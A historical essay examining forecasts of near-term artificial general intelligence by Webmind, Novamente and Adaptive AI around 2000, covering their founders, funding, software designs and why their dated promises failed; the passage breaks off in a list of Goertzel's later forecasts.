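# Promises of near-term AGI by independent builders around 2000

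## The small companies and the idea of artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is software that can learn and perform the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Between about 1997 and 2010, a few small companies announced that they would build it in a few years and for a modest sum. The three most important here are Webmind Inc. of New York, which the mathematician Ben Goertzel founded with a group of friends; its successor, Novamente; and Adaptive AI, which the software entrepreneur Peter Voss started on his own. None of them delivered what it promised, but their founders wrote down their forecasts, often with dates. These forecasts are a record of how people estimate the work needed to solve a problem that nobody has solved.

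### What the builders meant by general intelligence

Narrow AI is software for one kind of task, such as playing chess or sorting documents. Voss's example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. He told Morhardt, who hosts Intel's podcast InTechnology, that the intelligence belonged to the engineers who worked out how to make a computer play good chess, and that the program could not even play checkers. In his view, a general system has a core ability to learn, and could become a doctor or a call-centre operator by studying, much as people do. He considers knowledge secondary to this ability, since a child knows very little but is still intelligent.

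Goertzel called the same ambition "real AI". Goertzel (2001), in *Webmind*, defined intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment", which leaves open how a system achieves them. Pei Wang, Webmind's director of research, instead defined an intelligent system as one that adapts to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has finite computing power, and tasks with deadlines can arrive at any moment. It has to guess where it cannot deduce, accept new knowledge even when this conflicts with the old, and reorganise its memory as it goes. Goertzel thought that any physical system meeting his own definition would need nearly all of these properties. He supposed that somebody might prove this mathematically, but he did not attempt a proof.

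Neither definition came with a measurement. Goertzel wrote that Webmind had no IQ test for its program, and he saw no practical use in the Turing test, in which a program has to pass for a human in typed conversation. He called it "a subjective decision" whether the program's goals were complex enough to count as intelligence. He also expected the first finished version to fall short of AGI, since it would be much stupider than people overall, though smarter in particular domains. He thought a version that could compete with people might follow a couple of years later.

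Goertzel planned to build what futurists call seed AI, a system that starts with a small set of abilities and is meant to learn the rest and later improve its own design. His team would begin by teaching a "Baby Webmind" about its world. They would then teach it programming and AI theory, which he thought an Internet program would learn more easily than weather or sex, since it would have no direct experience of either. After that, the program would rewrite its own source code. Each improvement would make it better at improving itself, and its intelligence would grow exponentially, though he expected it to take "years rather than hours" to reach a superhuman level. He hoped this would start the Singularity, the point beyond which machines smarter than people make the future impossible to extrapolate.

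The idea of a seed helps explain why a few dozen people could think the job was within their reach. They only had to write the part of a human-level mind that learns. But the whole difficulty then lay in the seed, and no one had a working one from which to judge how hard it would be to build. Even Vernor Vinge's essay on the idea, *Technological Singularity*, warns that devising the software would probably involve "lots of false starts". The economist Robin Hanson had a broader doubt. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) listed a "local singularity" with space colonies and private law as dreams in which some part of the world gets by with unusually little help from the rest. The hope that a small company's program would outgrow everyone else's fits that description. Hanson argued that the worldwide division of labour had made people rich, and he did not expect them to give it up soon.

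### Why universities had moved on

According to Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, AI began in the 1950s with the goal of building thinking machines. After several ambitious projects failed to reach that goal, Wang writes, the mainstream of the field gradually turned to specific problems and special-purpose solutions in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because researchers had come to see how hard the general problem was. By the late 1990s, an interest in general intelligence could harm a researcher's reputation. Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that until about 2002 he had thought it hopeless even to try building a community around the subject. At a workshop in 2006, he met many AI researchers who had ambitions to build general intelligence, and in some cases projects, but kept quiet about them to protect their reputations. He had recruited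 the participants largely from people he knew, so their accounts show that such researchers existed but not how common they were.

In 2001 Goertzel reproduced Voss's breakdown of the AI field. According to Voss, 80% of people in AI do not believe in the concept of general intelligence. Of the remainder, 80% think it impossible or very distant. Of those still left, 80% work on specialised projects for commercial or academic reasons, because results come quicker, and 80% of the rest have the wrong conceptual framework. That leaves about one AI researcher in 600 on what Voss regarded as the right track, and he added that nearly all of these lack the resources. The repeated 80% makes it plain that the figures were not based on a count. The breakdown is more useful as a list of motives, because it separates disbelief from career incentives. Goertzel also explained the situation historically, saying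 that AI theory had adapted to weak computers and had split into narrow specialities that no longer fitted together.

Rodney Brooks, a longtime MIT roboticist, saw the same history differently. Brooks (2018) wrote that human-level intelligence drew most researchers into AI during its first sixty years, and that their failure to get close to it is a sign that the goal is very hard, not that they lacked effort or brilliance. A determined small team could hope for quick gains if hardly anyone had tried to build general intelligence, but if able people had tried for decades, the team needed some reason to expect an easier time. Goertzel offered two reasons: hardware had just become "barely adequate", and cognitive science had advanced enough for his team to know what to build. An outsider could roughly check the claim about hardware but had to take the one about cognitive science on trust.

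### Another home: investors, mailing lists and private money

Webmind was funded by private investors rather than research funding, and its first money did not come from venture capital. *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), a memoir written a week after the company closed, describes how venture firms turned the founders away until the family of one co-founder, Lisa Pazer, put in enough money for a few months. A *Wall Street Journal* column about the company then brought in money from wealthy readers. A partner in the first venture firm to invest used to recommend Webmind to others as "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see", because they would either become incredibly rich or be able to tell people about an interesting swindle. Another investor, asked whether the software would work, wondered what "work" meant. Goertzel thought that a few of the individual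 backers understood the project but that most were betting on clever people in the middle of a boom. According to his curriculum vitae, he helped to raise $21 million in total, but that sum is poor evidence that informed people had examined the plan and found it sound.

This funding was also fragile. Enthusiasm for e-commerce had died by mid-2000, according to the Institute of Network Cultures' *the rise and fall of dotcommania*, and Webmind did not last another year. Private patronage continued on a smaller scale. Goertzel's curriculum vitae lists a $100,000 grant for AGI research from the Jeffrey Epstein Foundation in 2001.

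Mailing lists gave the builders an audience that did not find their goal embarrassing. Extropians and SL4 were email lists on which futurists discussed machine intelligence, nanotechnology and life extension. Hanson, who wrote for such readers, admitted that most people who were "smart" and "knowledgeable" by ordinary measures did not share their expectations. Voss announced his company on SL4 in a message to "Friends/ Futurist/ Thinkers" that asked for staff, partners and investors. He said programmers needed no AI experience because the project covered totally new territory. In *Re: Adaptive Intelligence Inc*, a reply sent the same evening and preserved in the Extropians archive, Ust (2001) offered to take a low-level programming job, though his field was quality assurance, and said that he had passed the offer along. This exchange suggests how a founder without a university or a research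 budget looked for staff and money, but it does not show how much of either the lists brought in.

### The ventures and their people

The main dates are these.

- 1997: Goertzel starts programming his AI system in April. The company follows in August under the name Intelligenesis Corporation, according to Goertzel, Wang and colleagues, in *Digital Intuition*, a manuscript about the system, and later becomes Webmind Inc.
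- Early 1998: the seed money arrives, and with it the first hired specialists. At one point the company employs 130 people, 60 of them in Brazil.
- 2 April 2001: Webmind closes. Several dozen of its AI staff carry on without pay while Goertzel looks for money for a successor firm.
- 2001: Goertzel starts Novamente LLC, which he leads until 2011, with a team of about 15 programmers and scientists.
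- 10 December 2001: Voss announces a company "tentatively called" Adaptive Intelligence Inc, the later Adaptive AI.

The field was small, and the same people appear repeatedly. Wang, Webmind's first paid employee, brought his own half-finished thinking machine, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, and much of it went into Webmind's reasoning module. Cassio Pennachin was a 21-year-old student in Belo Horizonte when he answered an online job advertisement in 1998. He offered to work free for a month and rose to manage Webmind's AI development, and he continued to write and edit with Goertzel for years afterwards. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, had also worked for Goertzel. Voss came from outside the company, but Goertzel was quoting him with approval eight months before Adaptive AI existed.

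Because of this overlap, the ventures were not fully independent tests of whether a small team could build AGI. Novamente's leader and line of work both came from Webmind. Adaptive AI was closer to an independent test because it had a different founder and theory, but it drew on the same circle for ideas and encouragement.

### How the name came about

The term "AGI" also came from this circle. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel dates it to around 2002, when he and Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel thought it was too provocative, since narrow AI is real too, and emailed friends for alternatives. Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked pizzazz but accepted it because he had no better suggestion.

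The editors objected to "strong AI", the term that the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred, for two reasons. It unfairly implied that existing programs such as Deep Blue were weak, and philosophers already used it for a thesis that John Searle had formulated, about whether a system that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "Artificial general intelligence" kept the familiar "AI" and recalled the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel granted that the new name was imperfect, because no real system is totally general and nobody is quite clear what intelligence means.

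Voss remembers the event differently. He told Morhardt that he, Goertzel and Legg decided to write a book together, tried out various titles and settled on this one as a group. TechRadar's *Well the end of aging and death wouldn't be bad*, a 2024 interview with Goertzel, likewise credits a group that included all three men. The versions agree on the book but differ on whether one person or three came up with the phrase. Goertzel's version is slightly more credible because he credits someone else. However, all of these are recollections, and the emails that might settle the matter are not public. Goertzel and Voss date the book to 2005, while Wang dates it to 2006.

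Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had written of "advanced artificial general intelligence" before any of the three. He used the phrase in passing in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on how molecular manufacturing and automated arms production might destabilise relations between military powers. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's use only some years after his own book had its title.

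The term "artificial general intelligence", now used by laboratories and newspapers, spread partly through a fund-raising effort by one of the companies that promised to build it. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that a main goal of promoting the idea was to make it easier to attract money and volunteers to his own projects. In 2005 he asked Bruce Klein, a futurist whose chief interest was human immortality, to raise funds for AGI research. Klein had little luck with investors and concluded that the subject needed a higher profile first. This led to a 2006 workshop in Bethesda, which the organisers funded themselves and about 40 researchers attended, and to a yearly conference from 2008.

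### The four parts of a promise

A promise of near-term AGI can have four parts: a target, a date, a condition and a stated confidence. Goertzel included all four in one sentence in April 2001, just after Webmind's collapse. He wrote, "Assuming this funding is secured, we believe we can complete the first-version Webmind", and gave the time as "within 9-24 months, depending on various factors".

The target was a program that knows who and what it is, holds intelligent conversations and learns from its experience in various domains. Checking whether it had been met would require deciding what counts as an intelligent conversation. The deadline depended on when the period started. It was April 2003 if the period started on the day of writing, but if it started when the money arrived, it might never have begun. If the money never came, a missed date would not refute the prediction. The prediction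 was introduced with "we believe", which could mean 55% or 95% confidence.

The date in a forecast can also change while the target stays much the same. In March 2001, when the company was still open and had a team of about 45, Goertzel and colleagues estimated that it would take one to three years to build a program that could converse intelligently, and a further one to three to build one that could modify its own code. A few paragraphs later they gave the first estimate as one to four years. They called these "very gutsy claims" and admitted that AI had a history of similar ones that came to nothing. Within about a month, the upper end of the forecast had ranged from four years to two, and the two-year figure came after the company had run out of money.

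Voss announced that December that he was aiming for a "general intelligence software engine", but he gave no date. His appeal for staff and investors implied, without saying so, that the work depended on finding them. His only word of caution was "probably", which he applied to the claim that the engine would be the first of its kind. By 2024 Goertzel was telling TechRadar that he personally expected human-level AGI within three to five years, and he no longer made the date depend on funding.

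## Webmind and the design that seemed complete

Webmind based its forecasts on real software, the Webmind AI Engine. In the spring of 2001, as the company was failing, Goertzel described the engine at length in a memoir, a design overview and a manuscript with colleagues, recording what the team had built and what it could not yet do. Even in a notice that bankruptcy was "extremely likely", Webmind called the engine the world's most advanced AI system and said it would display "true human-level intelligence" when complete. The engine had been "scheduled for completion in mid-2002".

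### A theory of mind in search of a computer

The design began with the psynet model, a theory of mind that Goertzel had developed in four academic books before he started the company. In this model, a mind is a large population of small, partly independent agents. The agents recognise patterns in the world and in one another, and they create, change and destroy other agents. An agent that receives attention passes some of it on to related agents, so activity spreads from one idea to the next. Thoughts and feelings are groups of agents that sustain one another. These groups settle into two overlapping arrangements, a hierarchy from the general to the specific and a looser web of associations. Goertzel explains the self in terms of agents that recognise a pattern in the mind as a whole.

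Limited memory is central to the theory. A mind cannot keep every agent it creates, so it forgets most of its observations and keeps the patterns it found in them. On this view, reasoning makes up for missing memories. Goertzel gives the example of a mind that has forgotten particular birds but still knows that birds fly. If it also knows that flying objects can fall, it can infer that birds can fall without remembering one that did. The same limits explain why short-term memory is small. It has to try out many combinations of the items it holds, and N items can form 2^N groups, so seven items give 128 groups and twenty give more than a million.

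Many different programs could fit this theory. In his memoir, Goertzel admitted that he had learned from it how not to build a thinking machine and which general direction to take, but not exactly what to build. He had tried for years to turn it into rigorous mathematics and failed. He made much stronger claims in an early, undated white paper on business uses of the software, where he wrote that the program was based on "a comprehensive mathematical model of the mind as a whole". He called it "the first unified computational mind", with integrated systems for perception, action, language and memory, and said it ran efficiently on powerful stand-alone computers. By 2001 he was writing that the team had neglected action, that its first method of learning language had not worked well, and that the program was far too slow.

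Finding suitable hardware had taken years. *Webmind's Digital Environment*, an unpublished manuscript by Ben Goertzel and his father Ted, describes the search. Ben first wanted some kind of biological computer, but the technology seemed at least two decades away. He then tried a Cray supercomputer in Nevada, whose processors all had to do the same thing at the same time. This suited mathematics better than a mind made of independent agents. From Australia, he used the Connection Machine, a supercomputer whose processors could work independently, but it was awkward to program and not much faster than a network of good workstations. By the mid-1990s, networks of ordinary PCs were overtaking both supercomputers.

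His first prototype, written in Haskell in 1994, used up the computer's memory and did little else. He chose Java for the 1997 version because the same Java program can run on almost any machine, and he hoped that a single mind would eventually spread across the Internet. His theory described a mind in which everything happens at once. A large Webmind needed hundreds of millions of software objects that all constantly needed processing, but the computers that usually ran it had four processors each, so the team had to imitate this simultaneous activity. Goertzel and Goertzel called such programming "exceedingly difficult, though not impossible".

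### How the parts were meant to work together

In the software, the psynet agents became nodes, links and "wanderers". A node stands for a thing such as a word, a concept, a set of data or an action. A link stands for a relationship between things, such as one resembling another or being a kind of it. Wanderers move from node to node and build new links. According to the overview, there are about 100 types of node and a dozen types of link. Goertzel and colleagues write that a link typically carries one number for the strength of the relationship and another for the system's confidence in that strength. The team also devised a formal language, KNOW, for entering facts. In KNOW, "John gives the book to Mary" becomes a "give" relation between John, Mary and a particular book, followed by the numbers 1.0 and 0.9, presumably the relation's strength and the system's confidence in it.

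Goertzel at first hoped that a fairly uniform network of this kind would be enough, but experiments in 1998 changed his mind. Running the network across many machines was a large job in itself, and he concluded that a small collection of agents would not produce much intelligence and that a really smart system would need billions. From late summer 1998, within about a year of the company getting its first money, the team therefore divided the program into modules, each with agents specialised for one aspect of intelligence, much as the brain has specialised regions. The company's founding theory, the psynet model, had left most of the design still to do. Goertzel and colleagues wrote that the model still seemed workable in principle but was not enough on its own to create a thinking machine.

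The reasoning module drew on Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. Wang had been developing it for about a decade, and Goertzel called it his second favourite AI system. It works under the limits on knowledge and resources that Wang had included in his definition of intelligence, whereas ordinary logic derives what must follow from axioms. The team later added its own alternative, Probabilistic Term Logic, which was similar but based on probability theory.

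The language module turned sentences into nodes and links. An evolutionary module created new concepts and procedures by keeping and recombining the candidates that did best. The "psyche" module held goals, feelings and motivations. Other modules handled numerical data, categories, short-term memory, models of users, and the program's model of itself.

The modules were supposed to compensate for one another's known weaknesses. Agents resembling a neural network would find loose associations to guide the reasoning module, which could not try every inference. The evolutionary module would generate new concepts, and the reasoning module would evaluate them. The plan was sensible, but it meant that a fault in one module could spoil the work of the rest.

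### Almost there, twice

The seed money of early 1998 was enough for about three months. The founders accepted that the thinking machine might not be ready by then, and they planned to support themselves by predicting financial markets until it was. Goertzel later remarked that business would have been good if the program had managed human-level conversation "after a year of work, in early 1999", which suggests how fast he had hoped to progress. He may have missed an earlier date, before the company existed. A hostile blog post, *webmind is terrible thing to waste* (2008), quotes him as promising to put a prototype on his website for the public to see "in mid-1997". If the quotation is accurate, he expected to have a prototype within a few months of starting to program.

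In 1999 the modules began to work together, and the team thought that real intelligence was very close. The AI staff were so enthusiastic that even the business staff were getting excited. But the program's core, which Goertzel and his co-founder Ken Silverman had designed before any modules existed, could not support them all. After a difficult debate, the team decided to rewrite the core from scratch. Pennachin's group in Brazil did most of this work between autumn 1999 and early 2000.

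Language was a harder problem, because better engineering could not solve it. The team had wanted the program to learn language by extracting patterns from texts. This worked badly, so the team turned to collections in which linguists had recorded grammatical rules and marked the structure of sentences. These helped for some purposes, but a general learner also has to be able to correct the rules its programmers give it. In PrincetonInfo's local newspaper report *Artificial IQ*, the company's computational linguist Karin Verspoor described the further problem of turning an abstract relationship, such as the similarity of a cat to a lion, into a grammatical sentence. The report described the program as still in its infancy, which was a more accurate account of the technology than the company's white paper gave.

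The team planned to raise the program like a child. "Baby Webmind" would live in a small world of files, directories and financial data, where people would chat with it and press buttons to reward or punish it. Its chief goal would be to increase a number representing its happiness, which would go up when the people were happy, when the program discovered something interesting, and when somebody pressed the reward button. It would base the meaning of words on what it had done, understanding moving house by analogy with moving files between directories, and eating by analogy with breaking a text into parts.

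For this, the program needed to learn procedures as well as facts, so the team devised a framework of small action programs called schemas. The program would learn these through simulated evolution and reasoning. According to the design overview, schema learning used an inordinate amount of computing power. The team intended to spread the work over thousands or even millions of computers on the Internet, using a lighter companion program called Webworld.

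During 2000 new ideas stopped coming, and the team began to reduce the number of agent types. Goertzel took this as a sign that the design was nearly final. By the end of the year the programmers had written nearly all the code they thought the design needed, and he again believed they were close to their goal and ready to start teaching the program. But his explanation of how a program could understand houses and meals was still a conjecture. In April 2001 he wrote that the team had not got this part of the system working, and added, "Maybe in a few months."

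### Version 0.5

At the start of 2001 the team completed version 0.5, the first to run all the modules together across many machines. It contained millions of nodes and billions of links. Goertzel reported "only two small problems". First, the program ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it seriously. At 200 times too slow, an hour's lesson would take more than eight days. Second, the program had hundreds of numerical settings that affected one another. They controlled such things as how speculative its reasoning was, its associations, its simulated evolution and the traffic between machines.

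The parameters were hard to set because they interacted. Suppose there are 100 parameters with two possible values each. If they act independently, an engineer can change one at a time and find the best setting of all of them in 101 runs. If any parameter can change the effect of any other, testing them one by one may not lead to a good setting among the 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations. Engineers have better methods than trying every combination, but these also need many runs, and the program was too slow for that. The team was also debugging the program while tuning it, so a poor result could come from a bad setting or from a mistake in the code. Goertzel observed that evolution had taken millions of years to tune the brain's parameters, yet he expected his team to tune the program's in months.

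He had some grounds for hope. One of the Brazilian engineers had just rewritten the most critical parts of the engine's thinking, its "cognitive core", in about 5,000 lines of C, a faster language. The team believed that this and other changes would speed up the program by several orders of magnitude. The whole system had over 750,000 lines of Java, most of which handled infrastructure such as communication between machines. The C core is evidence that the programmers had learned which parts of their system mattered, since they could not have written it in 1998. It is also a reason not to measure progress towards a thinking machine by lines of code, because the part meant to do the thinking made up less than 1% of the total.

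In March, Goertzel and colleagues had estimated that "in theory" 85–90% of the code for real AI existed. They wrote that most of what remained was testing, tuning, teaching, adding specific knowledge and making the program efficient. In his memoir, Goertzel called the program a "¾ finished thinking machine". Neither estimate included a way to measure what a finished machine would require, and the remaining tasks were the ones that would show whether the earlier work had succeeded.

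They had also drawn up a schedule before the company closed:

| Version | Due | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation Engine 0.7 | Autumn 2001 | Hold simple conversations in KNOW about files and company information |
| Conversation Engine 0.8 | February 2002 | Hold simple conversations in English |
| AI Engine 1.0 | Autumn 2002 | Converse intelligently, as well as search and analyse texts |
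| AI Engine 2.0 | December 2003 | Prove theorems, and analyse and improve its own source code |

The authors called these dates very rough and warned that the bankruptcy had already made them obsolete, but the schedule still gives an idea of how they pictured the remaining work. They expected to redesign the engine for speed in three to six months, alongside the rest of the research. If this took six months from March, it would finish just as the first conversational version was due. They then allowed well under a year to get from simple English to intelligent conversation, although they had not yet taught the program to converse at all. The bankruptcy notice gave an earlier date, mid-2002 instead of autumn 2002, and promised human-level intelligence rather than conversation that might not be very human-like.

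A week after the closure, Goertzel wrote in the memoir that he thought the team could avoid another complete rebuild. But about two months after the closure, he wrote in the overview that a "furious rearchitecture" was in progress and that it was not yet clear whether this would produce an entirely new codebase.

### The textbook test

By early 2001 Goertzel and colleagues considered their design "apparently complete". Complete here means that they believed it accounted for every function general intelligence needs, not that anyone had shown it worked. Their main evidence was a test on paper. They could open any textbook on cognitive science or human psychology and explain in detail how their design covered every aspect of the mind it mentioned.

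This test had some value, because a design that omits memory or action is incomplete and a textbook is a good way to notice the gap. The Webmind of early 1999 would probably have failed it, since the team had hardly thought about action. Goertzel also criticized rival projects mostly for what they left out. He thought that some had hardware but no theory of mind, and that others dealt with knowledge but had no plan for a program that could act and learn for itself.

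The test checks only that the designers have a component in mind for each function on a list, not that the component performs the function or does so fast enough to be useful. Webmind's first design, for example, called for the program to acquire language by finding patterns in texts. That approach failed when the team tried it, but it would have passed the test. The designers also acted as their own examiners, and anyone who has spent three years on a theory of mind can explain almost any textbook chapter in its terms.

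The larger difficulty is that a list of functions doesn't show how the components affect one another. Goertzel described version 0.5 as having dozens of types of cognitive processing. Even 24 types make 276 pairs, before counting larger groups, and an engineer can't learn from a textbook on the mind whether one piece of software will overload another, deprive it of resources or give it bad data. Goertzel and colleagues admitted that the system was so inefficient that they had not tested all of its processes in realistic situations "or in interesting combinations".

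Their own theory made this the most important thing to test. They held that "the real intelligence of the system" lay in knowledge that would emerge from interactions between different kinds of nodes and links. Goertzel also argued in the overview that the best way to build one aspect of mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it within an integrated system. If he was right, even modules that each worked well alone would have been weak evidence that the connected system would think. The case for the complete design therefore depended on the theory, which was not specific enough to predict how this program would behave.

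The team was also confident because it no longer felt any need to add new kinds of agents. Designs do tend to settle as they near their final form, so this could mean the design was right. But most of Webmind's earlier changes came from trying things and seeing them fail, and the program was too slow for serious experiments, so the team may have lost the means to find out where the design was wrong. The reasoning module also still existed in two versions with different mathematical foundations, so the team had not settled every important choice even on paper.

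None of this proves the design was wrong, because Version 0.5 never ran fast enough for a fair test and the company closed before the team could fix it. The textbook test gave Goertzel reason to think he had a candidate worth building, but he treated it as evidence that the hard part was over and based his dates on that.

### The products and the money

Webmind needed income while it built the engine, and in 1998 its founders assumed that they would sell products based directly on it. They started with market prediction at the suggestion of Pazer, a former market analyst, who wanted a program that could combine the news with the numerical data that quantitative analysts used. In the white paper, Goertzel reported early results in which the software predicted the direction of the Dow Jones index correctly 63.5% of the time with numerical data alone, and 90% of the time when text from the news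 was added. Adding the text also raised profit on the index from 63.8% to 172.3% in a year of simulated trading. These were the company's own figures, and its shortage of cash suggests that the software could not really predict the Dow so accurately.

John Rogers reported in the trade press that the idea might sound like science fiction but could prove invaluable to financial firms struggling to make sense of news and data. But Goertzel found it almost impossible to persuade anyone that a market prediction system worked, because there were so many frauds and so many clever people who had fooled themselves. The predictor was eventually used to run a small hedge fund. The company also developed software for sorting documents into categories. Goertzel rated it at 98% accuracy, compared with 40–60% for competing products, and it found a few customers, including the American office of a large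 Swiss bank.

These products relied less and less on the AI Engine. The team found that simpler programs could predict markets and sort texts without the engine's overhead. The later products used the engine only indirectly, through rules it exported about how words relate. Good sales might have kept the company alive, but investors would have learned little from them about whether the engine could think.

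Money was short almost from the start. A last-minute loan from a friend rescued the company in late 1998, and more than once the payroll money reached the bank only a couple of hours before the cheques went out. In early 1999 a small Chicago venture firm invested. Andy Siciliano, a former head of foreign exchange at the bank UBS, then became chief executive and brought in his own and his associates' money. In the press release on his appointment, the company, then called Intelligenesis, reported more than 50 staff, and Goertzel said it would focus on financial products while maintaining the core AI work. For a while the founders were trying to persuade venture capitalists to invest less than the venture capitalists wanted to.

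By March 2001 the AI team had roughly 30 people in Brazil and 14 in New York, about a third as many as the whole company employed at its peak. According to his CV, Goertzel helped raise $21 million. If the company spent all of it, it spent an average of about $550,000 a month from early 1998 until it closed, on sales, products and offices as well as research.

In the summer of 2000 an overseas media company agreed to invest. According to the bankruptcy notice, it withdrew after eight months of negotiation, during arrangements to wire the money. Webmind blamed the bankruptcy on this withdrawal. Goertzel writes in his memoir that a replacement funding round also largely collapsed, because of a minor scandal about one of the investors. By then Webmind had large debts and small revenues, and new investors did not want to pay its old debts. Goertzel and the other technical managers spent days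 at a time deciding which of their friends to dismiss. The Brazilian office, which had heard only vague reports of the trouble, learned from a short email that it was everyone's last day.

### Goertzel's diagnosis

In the memoir, Goertzel considered several explanations for the company's failure. One was bad luck, since the company would have survived if its main backer had not pulled out at the last minute. But he thought it a cop-out to stop there, because the company had been unprepared for misfortune. His biggest lesson was probably "it's the marketing, stupid". The company had lacked an attractive, easy-to-sell product, and it had learned too late that customers would pay for help using its software as well as for the software itself.

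These explanations account reasonably well for the bankruptcy. Many technology firms with simpler aims failed in the same months. But the explanations do not show why the team had not built a thinking machine. Even if the media company had paid, the program would still have been hundreds of times too slow, and nobody would have known how to tune it. A better sales force would have given the team more time to work on those problems, but nobody knew how long they would take to solve.

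Goertzel wrote that it would be easy to blame the failure on the AI's slow progress, but that there had been no way to speed it up. He argued that creative research is inherently inefficient because a team has to go partway into dead ends and back out again, and "can hardly ever be sure about anything". The project's history supports his account, from the uniform network to the language learning that did not work. But in the same month that he used this argument to excuse the dates he had missed, Goertzel set new ones. The same uncertainty applied to the remaining work, so a team that had yet to tune or teach its program had little basis for naming the season in which it would converse.

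Goertzel also wished he had raised enough money for five years at the start, as companies that design computer chips sometimes do. That money would have lasted from early 1998 until early 2003, a few months past the planned date for version 1.0. But the comparison with chip companies fits less well than he suggests. By his own description, a chip company begins with a well-understood overall design and then spends years on the details. Webmind began with a theory that did not specify a program, and it changed its approach to modules, language and action along the way. With five years of secure funding, the team could have repaired version 0.5 and found out whether the design worked. That would have been a valuable experiment, but Goertzel was offering investors a product with a delivery date.

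Elsewhere in the memoir, Goertzel worried about becoming "the Charles Babbage of AI". Babbage designed a mechanical computer in the nineteenth century that was too complicated to build with the technology he had. The comparison is generous to Goertzel's design, since it assumes that the plan was sound and only the machinery was lacking. The speed of version 0.5 fits this assumption. But given the untuned parameters and untested combinations, faster computers might only have shown sooner that the plan needed more changes.

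### The rocket and the three-month machine

Goertzel noticed that some staff outside the AI group resented the time and money spent on the engine, while those who worked on it thought it ridiculous to stop at such a point. He illustrated the disagreement with a short dialogue about 45 engineers building the world's first rocket. They are about to fit the nosecone when the money runs out, though they also need to rework the ignition system to avoid explosions. The investors point out that the rocket doesn't fly, and the engineers reply that of course it doesn't, because it isn't finished.

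Goertzel sides with the engineers, but the investors in his analogy fairly ask whether something else will need rebuilding after the nosecone. At Webmind something did, after the first "almost there" in 1999 and again after the second. Rocket engineers also have better grounds for confidence than Goertzel had, because they can fire an engine on a test stand, measure its thrust and calculate whether it will lift the weight. Webmind's engineers could not calculate the intelligence of the whole system from the performance of its modules. They felt close to success because they knew the system well, and they had felt the same way two years earlier.

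People who knew the system well also disagreed about how long it would take to build a thinking machine. One member of the technical staff was going home to Bulgaria to build his own, alone in his apartment, and expected to need three months. Another planned to build one while wandering around Europe and thought it would take years. Both found the Webmind engine too complicated and wanted to try something simpler. Goertzel, who was still trying to raise money for the Webmind engine, estimated that it would take 9 to 24 months.

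## Novamente and forecasts conditional on funding

By June 2001 Goertzel was asking investors to back a biology software company instead of a thinking machine. In *Cognitive Bioscience*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, Goertzel (2001) proposed a firm of about a dozen former Webmind staff that would sell programs for analysing gene and protein data. He wanted $1 million, expected the firm to make a profit within about a year of getting it, and projected revenues of at least $20 million for 2003. The profits would pay for "more and more ambitious real AI development".

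He had found that investors were much more willing to discuss this than pure research. Commercial work under the name Novamente kept supporting his AGI research for most of the decade. His forecasts from those years mostly describe what he could achieve if somebody paid for the research itself.

### From Webmind to Novamente

Novamente can be read as "new mind" and is also Portuguese for "again". Goertzel kept Webmind's core algorithms and some of its leading people, with Pennachin as his fellow chief architect, but replaced most of the code. He blamed Webmind's slowness on Java, which had not improved in large systems as fast as his team expected. So the team began rewriting the design in C, with a completely different software architecture, and by 2007 Novamente was a C++ system.

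Like Webmind, Novamente kept its knowledge in a network of nodes and links. Its two main methods of learning on this network were Probabilistic Term Logic, a reasoning system that Webmind's team had devised, and the Bayesian Optimization Algorithm (BOA), a form of evolutionary learning. BOA builds a statistical model of which features occur together in good candidates and generates new candidates from that model. This makes it less likely to break up combinations that work than if it recombined good candidates more or less at random.

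In Novamente the candidates were small programs in the form of branching trees. In *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, a message containing part of a draft book on the design, Goertzel (2004) wrote that whether these two methods would be enough depended on whether BOA could learn trees of 500 to 1,000 nodes once the two were combined more closely. If it could, he thought the design "almost surely" needed no other learning algorithm.

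The size matters because the number of possible programs grows quickly with it. If every branching point has two branches, a tree of about 500 nodes can take more than 10^140 different shapes, even before instructions are assigned to the nodes. No computer could try them all, so the method has to find useful programs after trying a tiny fraction. Goertzel had named an experiment that somebody could run, which is unusual for a claim about AGI. But he also admitted, three years after Webmind's team had called its design apparently complete, that he did not know whether a central part would work at the scale he needed.

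The plan for teaching the program changed too. Baby Webmind was supposed to learn from files and financial data, whereas Novamente was to have a simulated body in a three-dimensional world. In December 2004 the project's non-profit arm appealed for $80,000 so that by the end of 2005 the program could control a body and interact with people and objects through movement and language.

Progress was slower than that. Goertzel (2007), a talk published by the futurist organisation Terasem, described the simulated world as just getting started and still a bit buggy. A human teacher controlled one humanoid figure and the program controlled another, which walked awkwardly. The two figures played fetch, and the teacher would hide an object to test whether the program remembered that the object still existed, a skill the psychologist Jean Piaget had studied in infants. The team had not yet done much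 with language.

Novamente funded itself by using parts of the system in consulting projects. Its customers, who included the US National Institutes of Health and the Army's Intelligence and Security Command, wanted fairly simple software for finding patterns in data or analysing text. None wanted to fund what Goertzel called the long and difficult process of building a system that could understand itself. He had already complained in 2004 that this income was "*massively* too sluggish". The AGI design was a spare-time project until shortly before the 2007 talk, when three people began working on it full time.

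In 2008 Goertzel founded OpenCog, an open-source project that took over the design under the names OpenCogPrime and later CogPrime. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, paid for some of the early work. *Goertzel CV May 2021* (Goertzel, 2021) lists six years at Hanson Robotics, which makes humanoid robots, and work as chief scientist of several companies that grew out of SingularityNET, his platform for running AI programs on a decentralised network. His current version of the design, OpenCog Hyperon, adds neural networks to the logical reasoning and evolutionary learning that he brought from Webmind.

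### Twenty years of dates

Goertzel's April 2001 promise was a conditional forecast of the form "if we get this funding, we will reach this goal by this date". His main dated forecasts after Webmind are below.

- 2006: in a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", he gave ten years, provided that people really tried. The New Atlantis (2009) reports that at a conference three years later he said he had seven years left, which kept the date at 2016. The report mentions no probability.
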